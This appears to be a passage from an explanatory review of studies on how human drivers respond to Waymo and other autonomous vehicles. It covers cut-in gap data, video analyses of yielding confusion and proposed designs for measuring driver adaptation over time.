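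The measurements also contradict each other. The median smallest distance during a lane change was 12.10 metres and the median gap on entry was 7.58 metres, but the smallest distance during a lane change can't be larger than the distance at one moment of it. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's half-second minimum, whereas the example that Alhuraish and colleagues describe in detail took 2.5 seconds. The program may have been detecting something other than complete lane changes. Until someone resolves these problems, a difference of two metres is hard to rely on.

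The speeds are also weaker evidence that drivers exploit AVs than the paper suggests. The cars that cut in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, and 3.8 km/h faster when the target was human-driven. Alhuraish and colleagues call this a higher closing speed and interpret it as a sign that drivers expect the AV to accommodate them. But a faster car that moves in front is pulling away, which makes a short gap safer. The paper also states that in 91.4% of these cut-ins the AV was at least as fast as the car cutting in, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.9 km/h figure.

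The data contain 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human-driven cars as in front of Waymo cars, which the researchers attribute to Waymo's longer following distance. The simpler explanation is that each scene contains one Waymo car and often many human-driven ones. The data also include only the gaps that drivers accepted, and estimating a critical gap requires the gaps they rejected as well.

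The recordings show an AV responding to people, which the deceptive experiments mostly couldn't. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo car typically slowed by 2.4 km/h and human drivers by 1.4 km/h. A difference of 1 km/h is hard to see in a mirror, but if drivers notice it, they could learn that cutting in front of a Waymo car works.

Large datasets can contain few examples of a particular encounter. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) checked the time between one car and the next as a queue moves off in Waymo's recordings against separate data from Phoenix. Waymo's data had 1,788 cases of a human driver following another human driver but only 73 of a human driver following an AV. The Phoenix data had 110 and 10, respectively. With so few AV cases, researchers can't divide them by road, time of day or position in the queue and expect clear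 answers.

### Watching how encounters go wrong

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while testing self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen, *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic*, 2023). They looked for moments when road users misunderstood each other. The main problem was yielding, because the cars often failed to recognise when to stop or when somebody was stopping for them.

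One video shows a family waiting at the kerb. The car slows and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, it moves off and they jump back. Stopping normally means that a car is giving way, but this car's stop didn't reliably mean that. Although these are pedestrians, the misunderstanding would be similar with another driver.

Brown describes a version with drivers in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). At American four-way intersections, drivers work out who goes first partly from small movements. A self-driving car stops and takes a long time to decide. It may then start at the same moment as another car and stop again, leaving the other driver unsure whether it is going. The participant who complained about the green car in the merging experiment seems to have had much the same problem.

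Hannah Pelikan, who works on the same project and filmed self-driving shuttle buses, adds that a sudden stop can frustrate the people behind even when it is the safest response from a technical point of view. The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* also describes self-driving cars stopping in the middle of the road as soon as they detect a problem. Such stops could help explain early accident figures, which suggested that people run into the back of AVs unusually often, but the videos don't show how often a stop leads to a crash.

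Researchers can see from video that the AV waited, the other driver edged forward, the AV started and both stopped, a sequence that an average wouldn't show. But enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, and may favour impressive or embarrassing moments. Researchers can't calculate how common a problem is without knowing how many encounters went smoothly. Human drivers also hesitate and start at the same time. Scarì and colleagues value the realism of this work but point out that individual cases don't allow systematic evaluation.

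Passengers also give such accounts. A robotaxi user interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that "in Wuhan, drivers won't necessarily yield to you". But those drivers may not yield to anyone else either, and a passenger has no easy way to compare how they treat robotaxis with how they treat other cars.

### What happens as drivers get used to AVs?

The experiments and recordings so far don't show whether people change their driving after months of meeting AVs. The track experiments were short, and the published recordings don't identify drivers, so researchers can't follow the same person over repeated encounters. Participants in the merging experiment began to recognise the controller's cars within 40 trials, which suggests that some learning happens quickly. Scarì and colleagues leave open whether drivers would get used to the extra effort or find it increasingly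 stressful.

Researchers now have better opportunities to study how people react to cars that software really controls. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026 and still expanding, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Many people therefore meet AVs routinely, while others are about to meet their first. In November 2026, however, California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after several incidents, and the company suspended interstate driving nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. For now, new studies of how people behave around these cars will mostly have to use city streets.

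Comparing drivers in one city before and after a year of robotaxis wouldn't be enough to show that they had learned something about AVs, because the company updates its software during that year. If drivers leave smaller gaps at the end, they may be responding to a car that now drives differently. A second city, where robotaxis have been common for years, could help separate learning from the effect of the updates.

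In an invented example, the median cut-in gap in a new city falls from 10.0 to 8.8 metres during the first year. In the city with long experience, it falls from 9.0 to 8.6 metres over the same months. If drivers there have little left to learn, the 0.4-metre drop comes mostly from the software and other trends. Subtracting it from the 1.2-metre drop in the new city leaves 0.8 metres that could be due to growing familiarity.

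This works only if the software changes in the same way in both cities and no other local change affects one of them. It also measures the city as a whole, so it can't show whether individuals adapt. To learn that, researchers could install cameras in volunteers' own cars and record every encounter with an AV for a year. Volunteers would know they were in a study, but they might well stop thinking about it after several weeks of ordinary commuting.

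### Comparison with the deception studies

In the Leeds experiment, the cars moved alike under different labels, and people rated the "AV" without a display and the "human-driven" car about the same. The Delft merging experiment kept the label the same but varied the driving, and people felt less safe with the controller, so the similar ratings in Leeds did not carry over to it. The two tasks weren't identical, but together the results suggest that how an AV drives matters more to the people around it than what they think it is.

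Following distance is harder to compare. Soni and colleagues proposed that drivers adapt mainly in front of an AV rather than behind it. The shorter headways in Lyft's data are evidence against this idea, unless the filter produced them. The Texas experiment can't test it, even if its drivers did move closer, because the idea is about what people expect of AVs and those drivers didn't know they were following one.

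If Zhao and colleagues are right that drivers differ in how they follow a recognisable AV, the averages in Lyft's or Waymo's recordings will depend on who was driving nearby, and might change when the company moves to another city.

None of the deception studies included a car that stops, waits too long and then starts at the same time as the participant. Researchers could script a car to make the pauses that Brown and colleagues filmed, and present it to some drivers as an AV and to others as human-driven. If Liu is right that people treat AVs differently only when the AVs drive badly, the label should matter more in this experiment than it did in Leeds.
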